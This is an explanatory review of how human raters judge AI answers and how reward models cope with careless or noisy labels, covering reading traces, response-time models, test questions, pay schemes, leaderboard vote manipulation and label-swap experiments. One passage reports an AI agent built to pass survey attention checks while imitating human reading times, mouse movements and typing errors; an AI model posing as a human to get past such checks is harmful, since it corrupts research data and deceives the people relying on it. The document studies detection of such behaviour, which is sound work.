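In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied what raters read by having 300 people compare AI answers with all the text blurred. Moving the mouse over a word made it legible, and the software recorded how long the mouse stayed there. Eye tracking would give similar information but would require people to come to a laboratory. Each person judged 10 pairs for $3, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset, and a prompt and its two answers together averaged 356 words. The researchers named their dataset PreferRead.

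A word counted as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, raters read 59% of the prompt and 55% of the answers. Even a careful reader would score well below 100%, because people barely look at words such as "the". But raters rarely skipped words near the start of an answer and skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more of the answer they rejected, an average of 22 words compared with 16 in the answer they chose.

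This pattern could explain one of the biases on Lambert's list, the disproportionate influence of an output's opening on raters' choices. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters recognise the worse answer early and see no need to finish it. But some raters may have rejected an answer because they stopped before its best part. Researchers could test this by putting the same strong passage at the beginning or the end of an answer. If the answer won less often with the passage at the end, raters would be rejecting answers they had not finished reading.

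### Re-reading, hesitation and agreement

In 54% of trials, raters went back to text they had already left. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. Among raters who re-read anything, 74% finished on the chosen answer, perhaps to confirm their decision. In 18% of trials, raters went back and forth between the two answers, which the researchers call a loop.

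The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which means two raters agreed on roughly 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% under guessing. For three raters, this implies that about 44% of comparisons were unanimous, compared with 25% under guessing. The raters' choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, close to the 56% in Wu's choice-blindness experiment.

| Reading behaviour | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
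|---|---|---|
| Went back to an earlier part | More often | Less often |
| Looped between the answers | Less often | More often |
| Moves between parts of the text | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the last. Re-reading and looping both involve going back, but their results differ, possibly because a single return may be a final check by a rater who has nearly decided, while repeated switching suggests that the answers are hard to separate. The differences are small and probably less certain than the tests suggest. The comparison of reading times treats each pair of raters as independent evidence, but every rater belongs to two pairs on each item and judged ten items.

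De Langis and colleagues take the result for words read as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. But agreement does not establish quality, because two raters who both stop halfway through an answer will tend to agree even if the second half contains a serious mistake. PreferRead has no independent set of correct choices, so it cannot show how many mistakes raters missed by skimming. The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer to encourage raters to read that far.

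Mouse tracking may also change the reading behavior it measures. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, 20 people mentioned the tracking. Eight liked it, some because the small window of text helped them concentrate, and seven complained that it slowed them down. Raters who see ordinary text may skim more than the people in PreferRead did.

### No shared preference for one side

A rater who wants to finish quickly could always click the same side of the screen. PreferRead randomized which side each answer appeared on, so if raters shared this habit, one side would have won more often. De Langis and colleagues found no such bias, and their test statistic implies a split of about 50.5% to 49.5% over some 2,900 choices.

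If 10% of choices had been careless, automatic clicks on the left, the left-hand answer would have won about 55% of the time. Allowing for chance, the actual split is consistent with at most about 5% of choices being automatic clicks on one side.

However, an even overall split would also result if some raters always clicked left and others always right, or if they clicked at random. Checking each rater separately would reveal those who always clicked the same side. A rater with no side habit would choose the same side in all ten trials only once in 512 cases, so more than two or three such records among 300 raters would be suspicious. Neither check would detect random clicking, though it would lower agreement.

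### How the drift-diffusion model links choices and times

In PreferRead, slower reading was associated with disagreement, as expected if close decisions take longer. The drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of that connection, treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A when the total reaches +b and B when it reaches −b.

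The drift v is the difference in utility between the options, that is, how much more the person values A than B. The boundary b is the amount of evidence the person requires before deciding. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) interprets it as caution and gives the two formulas that matter here:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(2bv)

average decision time = (b/v) × tanh(bv).

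The function tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 when x is 0. If the options are equally good, v is 0 and the average time is b², in arbitrary units.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2bv, so choices alone determine only the product of b and v. A cautious rater with a mild preference and a hasty rater with a strong one can choose the same response equally often, and a reward model trained on either rater's choices would learn the same score difference.

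Response times add the most information when a preference is strong. Suppose b is 1. A person with v = 3 chooses A 99.8% of the time and a person with v = 4 chooses it 99.97% of the time, so a developer would need thousands of choices to tell the two people apart. Their average response times are 0.33 and 0.25, a difference the developer could detect with far fewer choices.

A simple calculation combines the two records. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(bv). Dividing it by the average time gives

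average choice / average time = v/b.

If everyone has the same boundary, this ratio ranks preferences by strength. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use the same relationship to train reward models. Their method includes a correction that stops small errors in the estimated times from carrying over directly into the rewards.

### Ranking times within one rater

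Some people read and click faster than others, whatever they prefer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within a group of similar judgements, such as those made by one rater or in one session, and uses only the order of the times. If a rater took 5, 9 and 20 seconds over three choices, training pushes the reward model to score the chosen answer higher in each pair, with the largest difference for the 5-second choice and the smallest for the 20-second one.

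ResponseRank ignores differences in overall speed because a rater who takes twice as long over every comparison produces the same order of response times. It assumes only that stronger preferences produce faster responses within each group, so the drift-diffusion formulas do not have to be exactly right. When a group contains a single comparison, ResponseRank becomes ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

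### Averaging over anonymous raters

Many datasets do not identify raters, or contain only one or two choices from each. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) developed a method for such datasets. The method is meant to estimate the average of people's utility differences, since counting choices can give the wrong result.

Suppose every rater has a boundary of 1, and 80% mildly prefer A (v = 0.5) while 20% strongly prefer B (v = −3). The average utility difference is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. But A wins 59% of the choices, because each vote counts the same however strongly the rater feels.

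The two groups have average response times of 0.92 and 0.33. Echenique and colleagues give each choice a weight that depends on its response time, then average the weighted choices. In this example, a choice made in 0.33 counts about ten times as much as one made in 0.92. They prove that with enough data the weighted average approaches the true average, even if each rater makes only one choice.

The weights depend on b, which the developer does not know. The method estimates b from the fastest responses, since people cannot answer until the evidence reaches a boundary. This step assumes that all raters share the same boundary.

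### Which tests used real times

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated response times. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real people's decisions, then tested its method on new choices and times simulated from those models. Sawarni and colleagues used a public collection of AI-generated images and simulated both the preferences and the response times using scores from an existing model. In both cases, the test data followed the drift-diffusion model by design.

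*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) tested whether a model could learn a new person's preferences from a few examples. It used simulated data and real choices between pairs of foods.

| Work | Simulated times | Real times | Result with real times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Yes | 227 crowdworkers comparing AI answers | No useful signal |
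| Echenique and colleagues | Yes | 98 people choosing between money now and more money later | Estimate slightly closer to the target |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | 42 people choosing between foods | Accuracy on new people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples |
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* | Yes, from models of real participants | Only to fit the models | None |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Yes | None | None |

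The gain in the money experiment was small. On a measure that equals 1 when an estimate points in exactly the right direction, the method reached 0.998, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at about 0.994.

Only Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times from people comparing AI answers. With simulated times, their method, ResponseRank, had matched Bradley–Terry training using 61% to 83% as much data. It performed poorly with the real times in MultiPref, a public preference dataset. Ranking pairs by how many of their four raters agreed worked much better and improved the score on the RewardBench 2 test by 3.0 points. However, agreement is also an imperfect measure of preference strength, because raters who all defer to a confident answer also agree.

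Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the MultiPref task hid the connection between response time and preference strength, because raters also spent time stating how strong their preference was, judging several separate qualities and justifying their choice. A more general problem is that reading time depends on length. The texts in PreferRead ranged from 52 to 825 words. At a third of a second per word, the shortest would take about 17 seconds to read and the longest more than four and a half minutes, even if the preferences were equally strong.

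Drift-diffusion models usually treat the time spent taking in the options as a constant that researchers can subtract. This assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a snack but not for two essays. Echenique and colleagues suggest including the effect of length in the model of preference. Subtracting an estimated reading time would be difficult because raters in PreferRead often seemed to decide before they finished reading.

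### Fast because sure or fast because careless

All these methods treat a fast answer as a strong preference. Survey researchers generally treat it as a warning. In Galesic and Bosnjak's experiment, faster answers late in a questionnaire were one sign of lower effort. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging labels given after abnormally fast reading as potentially low quality. A developer who discarded the flagged labels would lose some of those to which ResponseRank assigns the largest score differences.

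In the drift-diffusion model, a decision can be fast because the drift v is large, which reflects a strong preference, or because the boundary b is small, which means the rater needs less evidence to decide. Suppose an alert rater has a moderate preference, with v = 1 and b = 1. The rater picks the answer they value more 88% of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average. Fatigue then halves b, so the rater settles for less evidence. A second alert rater with b = 1 would need a v of about 4.33 to be as fast as the tired one.

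| Rater | v | b | Picks the better answer | Average time | Same choice when the pair is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, moderate preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 79% |
| Tired, same preference | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 61% |
| Alert, strong preference | 4.33 | 1 | Over 99.9% | 0.23 | Over 99.9% |

The tired rater and the rater with a strong preference take the same average time, but the tired rater makes a mistake in more than a quarter of choices, while the other almost never does. A single label and its response time are not enough to tell which of them made the choice.

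Reading traces are also ambiguous. A rater who looks at few of the words may be careless or may have seen that one answer was clearly worse, as de Langis and colleagues acknowledge. Their results better support the second explanation. Raters who disagreed read about 7% more slowly than those who agreed. If reading speed had depended mainly on how careful raters were, the slower raters should have been more accurate and so should have agreed more. But this is a difference between averages, and a small group of very fast, careless raters could be present without changing it much.

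In the Setswana labelling project, raters' speed did not predict agreement. Raters who are neither tired nor careless could also label a confident, wrong answer quickly because they don't notice the error.

### Repeating the comparison

Showing the same pair again would distinguish the two fast raters in the table. The tired rater would give the same answer 61% of the time, and the other almost always would. With five repeated pairs of this difficulty, the tired rater would repeat all five answers only about 8% of the time. These figures assume that the rater is equally tired on both occasions and does not remember the first choice.

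With enough repeated judgments of the same pair, a developer could also estimate the boundary, b. The natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the better answer equals 2bv, and the ratio of average choice to average time equals v/b. Dividing the log-odds by twice that ratio gives b². For the tired rater, the log-odds are 1 and the ratio is 2, so b² is 0.25 and b is 0.5. For the rater with the strong preference, the same calculation gives a b of 1. Preference datasets rarely allow this estimate because raters usually see each pair only once.

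Repeated questions would miss a rater who uses a consistent shortcut. Someone who always picks the longer answer has, in effect, a strong drift towards length, so they will be fast and consistent. Gold questions, which have known answers, could expose this rater if the longer answer is sometimes wrong. They would also expose the tired rater, who gets 27% of such choices wrong.

### When raters do not share a boundary

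Fatigue affects the usual training method and response-time methods in opposite ways. When the boundary falls from 1 to 0.5, the Bradley–Terry score difference falls from 2 to 1 because choices become less consistent. The ratio of average choice to average time rises from 1 to 2 because average time falls by a larger proportion than average choice. A method that assumes a constant boundary therefore estimates the preference to be twice as strong as before.

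If all raters were equally tired throughout, every estimate would double and the ranking would stay the same. The error matters when fatigue affects some comparisons more than others. If raters judge medical answers at the start of a shift and poems at the end, a preference between two poems could look stronger than one between two medical answers only because the raters were in more of a hurry.

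ResponseRank avoids comparing different raters but can still rank preference strengths incorrectly within one rater's session. An alert rater with v = 2 and b = 1 takes 0.48 on average. Later, with v = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the same rater takes 0.24. The rater responds faster when the preference is weaker, so ResponseRank would usually assign the weaker preference the larger score difference. Practice could have a similar effect, since raters also speed up as they learn a task.

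The simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues did not test for this. They kept the boundary fixed and varied the groups of judgements only by a factor that multiplied all the times in a group, which leaves the order within each group unchanged. Their method does let developers define the groups, so developers could compare times only within short stretches of a session. But shorter groups contain fewer comparisons to rank, so they reveal less about strength.

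The method for anonymous raters is more vulnerable to hasty raters. Echenique and colleagues prove that if raters have different boundaries, the boundary estimate approaches the lowest one in the group, because the hastiest raters produce most of the very fast responses. They say the result will still be roughly right if the boundaries are close together, but otherwise hasty raters can decide the outcome.

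Suppose 70% of raters are alert and prefer A, with v = 1 and b = 1. The other 30% are tired and lean towards B, perhaps because it is shorter, with v = −0.5 and b = 0.5. A wins 73% of the choices, and the average utility difference is 0.55 in its favour. With enough data, the method would settle on a boundary of 0.5 for everyone. People with such a low boundary would rarely take as long as the alert raters do unless they were nearly indifferent, so the method gives most of the alert raters' choices very little weight. Their preference of 1 counts as only about 0.12. The estimated average is then

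0.7 × 0.12 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.07,

which favours B. In this example, the outcome reverses once tired raters supply about a fifth of the labels. It would not take a huge dataset either, since with 1,000 labels the boundary estimate would already be about 0.52 on average. Simply counting the choices would have given the right winner.

Echenique and colleagues recommend estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people using the same interface or doing the same task. A developer who records when each shift began could also group labels by time worked. But raters tire at different rates, so within each group the estimate would again follow the hastiest people. Careless raters who are hasty from their first comparison cause the same problem, because an anonymous record of choices and times doesn't identify them as a separate group.

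## Test questions, repeated items and pay

Developers also plant test items among the ordinary ones to identify careless raters. An attention check contains an instruction, such as "choose the left-hand answer here". A gold question looks like an ordinary comparison but has a known answer. A repeated item shows the same pair again, sometimes with the two answers swapped.

The table gives the results to expect from four kinds of rater, if the correct answer is equally likely to be on either side.

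| Rater | Same choice when the pair is repeated | Same choice when positions are swapped | Passes an obvious gold question | Passes one with a confident, plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | Only if the right answer is longer | Only if the right answer is longer |
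| Spots obvious errors, otherwise trusts confidence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Fatigue can produce any of the first three patterns, so developers have to spread the tests over a session and compare early results with late ones. Developers can detect acquiescence by asking yes/no questions about single answers and making "no" the correct reply to half of them.

Only the last column detects deference. If 18 of 20 gold questions contain obvious errors and two contain confident, plausible ones, a rater who catches the obvious errors but always defers to confident answers will score 90%. A careful rater who doesn't know enough to spot the other two errors will get the same score.

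### When there is no right answer

Many preference comparisons have no known answer to test against. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that careful raters can legitimately prefer different outputs. Developers can't judge a rater by the trained model's performance either, because they learn it late and it depends on many raters' labels.

They assume that a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If an expert labels the same pairs, then

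P(rater matches expert) = ½ + ½ × η × c,

where c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), p is a careful rater's probability of preferring output A, and q is the expert's. If both probabilities are 60%, a rater who is always careful matches the expert 52% of the time, and one who is careful 80% of the time matches 51.6%. If both are 90%, the figures are 82% and 76%.

Close comparisons make expert checks expensive. Liu and colleagues calculated that in three of four public datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater, even with an ideal test that used the true preference probabilities. The fourth dataset contained mostly clear preferences and needed far fewer. A company that could afford so many checks could hire the experts as raters instead, but their labels would need checking too.

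Their alternative is to have raters label some pairs twice. The formula becomes

P(rater matches own earlier label) = ½ + ½ × η × (1 − δ),

where δ is the share of careful judgements that are really guesses. With δ at 0.1, the always-careful rater matches 95% of the time and the other 86%, a much wider gap than on close comparisons with an expert.

This advantage depends on why preferences are split 60 to 40. If 60% of people always prefer A, careful raters will repeat their choices. If each person would choose A 60% of the time, a careful rater's two labels will match only 52% of the time, and repeats will be no more informative than the expert was. The comparison between the two methods relied on assumed values of δ. The model also treats all carelessness as coin flips, so it doesn't account for consistent shortcuts.

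### How many repeated pairs are enough

Suppose one rater gives the same answer both times on 90% of repeated pairs and another does so on 70%. If a developer sets a minimum number of matches to tell them apart, chance can put the first rater below the minimum or let the second reach it.

| Repeated pairs | Matches needed to pass | Chance that the 90% rater fails | Chance that the 70% rater passes |
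|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 33 | 4% | 6% |

About 40 repeats are enough, which is 4% extra work for someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week. It would take about 470 to distinguish, with similar certainty, a rater who gives the same answer 90% of the time from one who does so 85% of the time. Both raters also need pairs of similar difficulty and enough time between showings to forget their first answers.

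Even with 40 repeats, many of the raters who fail may be reliable. If 100 of 1,000 raters are 70% consistent and the rest are 90% consistent, about 94 of the less consistent raters and 38 of the others will fail. Almost three in ten of those who fail would be reliable, so it would be fairer to retest them all than to dismiss them.

If careful raters never guess, the formula implies that a rater who is 90% consistent judges 80% of comparisons carefully, and one who is 70% consistent judges 40% carefully. But it assumes that a rater who pays attention to a pair the first time also does so the second time. If attention the second time is independent of attention the first time, η has to be squared, and the estimates rise to 89% and 63%.

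### Paying for consistency or agreement

Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of tying pay to these checks. One gives a fixed bonus to raters who reach a minimum number of matches, and the other pays in proportion to the share of checked items that match. They measure how much worse off the company is under each scheme than if it could observe the rater's care directly. With n checked items, this loss eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay and more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), under the bonus. Going from 40 checks to 160 would therefore cut the loss to a quarter under proportional pay and to about 43% under the bonus.

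The bonus does worse because a rater can lose all of it through one unlucky mismatch. Raters in the model dislike this risk, so the company has to pay them more to accept it. If they cared only about their average pay, proportional pay would work perfectly with any number of checks. These results come from mathematics and simulations. The model leaves out that real raters can earn full pay for consistency by always picking the longer answer without reading either, unless gold questions also affect their pay.

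Paying raters to agree with each other gives them a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, even when they prefer another. Suppose a rater prefers A but expects 70% of the others to choose B, and each match earns 10 cents. Choosing B earns 7 cents on average, and choosing A earns 3. If everyone reasons this way, a real 70–30 split becomes unanimous, and agreement between two raters rises from 58% to 100%. Raters who expect others to defer to a confident answer will choose it too, even if they have noticed a mistake in it.

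Some employers avoid these incentives by paying for time. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, worked with six in-house raters who were paid a daily rate regardless of how much they completed. Paying this way removes the reason to rush, but raters may still want to please their employer. When the researchers introduced a tool for highlighting words, all six raters called it useful, although one had never used it. The researchers suspect that some felt they had to praise it to keep their jobs.

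### Careless votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by the votes of unpaid visitors, and someone who votes only a few times can't supply 40 repeated judgments. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested how much careless votes could matter. It treated about 55,000 public votes as correct, replaced some of them, and followed the effect on three of the 64 models.

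| Model | Original rank | 5% random votes | 10% random votes | 10% votes rigged for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 41 | 29 |

Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless. When 10% of votes were replaced with random ones, one model rose five places and another fell five. Llama-2-13b fell with 5% random votes and rose with 10%, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on which votes are replaced. A move of five places may also reflect a small change in score, because models in the middle of a leaderboard often have similar scores.

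Such votes are hard to find because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues had four motivated computer science students judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve education, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27 across five aspects of quality, so a filter that removed people who disagreed with the rest would have removed careful raters. Comparing users' overall rankings of models requires many votes from each user but may work better, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are good.

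Later research has shown that a few votes can separate the top models. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, changed the leader of Chatbot Arena by removing two of 57,477 votes. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so two random mistakes would rarely have this effect. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) analysed nearly 1.7 million Arena votes and found that the order of clearly separated models could withstand up to about 2,000 forged votes, but it could give no such guarantee for the closest pairs.

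Defences have improved mostly against deliberate attacks. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes work with Arena's developers on bot protection, rate limits, detection of malicious users and other measures. These measures do little to stop genuine visitors from voting without reading the responses. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed, which reduces random error but not errors that consistently favour one side.

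*RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller leaderboard that ran at a conference and online, checked for careless votes. It counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and it dropped all votes from any browser whose votes mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed its checks. In a second round, voters also passed 161 of 167 attention checks. If each check had two options, the six failures would suggest random clicking on about 7% of the checks. A reading-time rule misses people who wait and then click carelessly, and it can discard quick but sound votes.

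Other filters compare each voter with the majority. *3D Arena* (2025), which ranks models that generate 3D objects, flagged 31 of 8,096 users because their votes differed too much from the consensus. Suppose most people agree with the consensus 70% of the time. Someone who clicks at random between two options will agree 50% of the time, and so might someone with unusual but settled taste. A test as strict as *3D Arena*'s would flag either of them after roughly 100 votes. Someone who votes only ten times would be flagged only if they disagreed with the majority every time.

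Repeated pairs would tell these two voters apart, because only the one with settled taste would answer them consistently. But filtering for consistency can also remove a point of view. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, the less consistent raters of harm also seemed more permissive.

### AI agents that pass attention checks

Attention checks are meant to catch inattentive people, but AI agents now pass them easily. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent from OpenAI's o4-mini and gave it a new invented identity for each run. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attention-check trials. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes, so the reading traces described earlier might not expose it.

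Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a managed platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific, which runs such a platform. In Prolific's own study, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the company's detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

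The best independent estimate comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that separated the two groups. None of the five was an ordinary attention check. The most effective test checked for unnatural typing, and others used hidden instructions that only software would read. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service using Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among those tested in person. Some of the online failures may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

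The tests failed to detect an agent whose designer knew them, but the agent cost $6.23 to run and the survey paid $1. The tests may also miss people who use AI for only part of the work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question.

None of these studies measured how many preference raters use AI. An AI agent that ranked answers would probably be consistent and do well on gold questions, and its labels would record a model's preferences as human ones. A typing test also has nothing to measure when raters only click on one of two answers. Asking for a written reason would give it some typing to measure, though the reason itself is weak evidence of a genuine preference.

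### Ties, training and the wording of the question

Developers can also change the task so raters have less need to guess. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons on Chatbot Arena: "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". On *RSI Arena*, which offered similar options, 288 of 1,291 accepted votes (22%) were for "tie" or "both are bad".

Without those options, these voters would have had to choose a winner. Suppose the other 78% favour an accurate answer over a confident one by 60 to 40. The accurate answer wins with 58% of all votes if the undecided voters choose at random, but loses with 47% if they all choose the confident one.

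The way developers count ties affects the scores. Suppose A wins 30 votes, B wins 10 and 60 are ties. If developers drop the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining votes, a lead of 1.10 in Bradley–Terry score. According to Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, which gives A 60% and a lead of 0.41. The second method reflects that most people saw no difference, but it treats a voter who couldn't judge the answers like one who found them equally good.

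A separate "cannot judge" button would distinguish these cases, and developers could send the pairs marked this way to experts. Discarding those pairs instead would remove the difficult comparisons on which raters are most likely to defer. Tired raters may also press the button to save effort, so developers should check whether its use rises during a session.

Shorter sessions might help with fatigue, but the evidence is thin. Raters in the Setswana project split their later batches into more sessions, and their agreement fell anyway. Raters also have to put effort into new instructions. Gooding and colleagues first asked raters to choose the best of five summaries, then changed the task to ranking as many of the best as they wished. They introduced the highlighting tool at the same time. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items as raters got used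 to the change.

Training can make labels more orderly by teaching raters a rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. They taught some participants to choose the route that earned more points and others to choose the one whose moves came closest to the best possible play. Both groups followed their rule more closely than untrained participants did. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some rules and settings.

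Only the simpler points rule carried over when participants moved to a new game. Participants who had learned the harder rule reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that learning both the rule and the new game tired them.

The researchers wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could check the result because they had told everyone what each game rewarded. There is no such scoring system for AI answers, and a rule for judging them can make labels more consistent while hiding what raters think. Raters trained to favour more detailed answers would agree more often and repeat their choices more reliably, even if many of them would have preferred a shorter answer.

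## Training a reward model on doubtful labels

Test questions, better pay and clearer instructions can reduce the number of doubtful labels, but some will still reach the reward model. Developers need to know how much harm those labels do and whether changing the training can undo it. Wu measured the harm by deliberately corrupting labels.

### Swapping labels in a real dataset

Wu created versions of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of those pairs. Wu trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

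One measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. In curves fitted to the results, the margin halved with 16% of labels swapped for the small model and 33% for the larger one. The other measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher. For the small model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance at 50%, when the labels no longer carried information.

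The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of this difference. If raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and 16% of labels are swapped at random, A's share falls to 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 77%, and the score difference drops from 2.20 to 1.22. Random swaps move every preference towards 50% but not past it, so with enough data the ranking stays the same. The smaller margins may also be harmless. If every score difference halved, a developer could halve the penalty for drifting and end up with the same language model.

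However, the change in accuracy understates how many rankings changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

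Wu also swapped 30% of labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest.

| Labels swapped | Test pairs the small model ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| The clearest 30% | 23% |
| The closest 30% | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Swapping the labels on the closest pairs nearly eliminated the reward margin in both models, while swapping them on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply more of what a reward model learns. This is true when the labels are correct, because training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability that the model still gives the rejected answer, which might be 45% for a close pair and 5% for a clear one. But when the labels are swapped, those probabilities become 55% and 95%, so a single mistake on a clear pair should do more damage. The experiment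 did not test why the opposite happened.

The result matters because raters are most likely to guess or defer on close pairs. But guessing would reverse only about half of those labels, and Wu reversed all of them. The condition therefore resembles raters who share a misleading shortcut more than raters who have stopped paying attention.

Random errors also affect some subjects more than others. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced labels with random ones, scores fell only a little on safety questions but further on reasoning and difficult conversations. An average over all subjects would understate the damage to those two.

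### What the best-of-N test measures

A reward model matters mainly for the answers it selects, so Wu tested the reward models with best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest among the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64. The reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the selected answers.

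Letting that model choose from more answers raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. Yet every corrupted model scored its own choices higher as the number of answers grew, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. Any scoring system, even a random one, would show this rise, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A reward model's score for its own selections is therefore not evidence of progress.

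A more serious limit is that the judge was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so a high score means only that an answer suits that judge. If the original raters favoured confident answers, the judge would too. The test therefore measures the harm from the added swaps but cannot detect errors that were already in the labels. It also uses best-of-N selection, which is simpler than reinforcement learning and does not change the language model itself.

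### Estimating each rater's reliability

If some raters are more careful than others, training could give their labels more weight. The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene, who proposed it in 1979 for cases where several people label the same items. It gives every rater a table of probabilities, C(t, k), for how often they choose label k when the true label is t. For any item,

probability that t is true ∝ (overall frequency of t) × (product of C(t, k) over the raters' labels).

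Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be right before the votes were counted, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being right despite losing the vote.

The developer knows neither the true labels nor the raters' accuracy, so the method estimates each in turn. It might begin with majority votes, work out how often each rater matches them, use those rates to re-estimate the true labels, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to preference labels, with ties as a third option. It also gives a comparison more weight in training when the reliable raters agree on it, so that a unanimous comparison can count up to twice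 as much as an evenly split one.

CrowdBT, a 2013 method by Chen and colleagues, builds reliability into the Bradley–Terry model. It gives rater s a reliability β between 0 and 1 and mixes the usual probability with its reverse:

P(s prefers A) = β × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − β) × sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)).

A rater with a β of 1 follows the scores, one with a β of 0.5 chooses at random, and one with a β of 0 chooses the opposite of what the scores predict. If the scores give A a 90% chance of being chosen, a rater with a β of 0.8 chooses A 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time.

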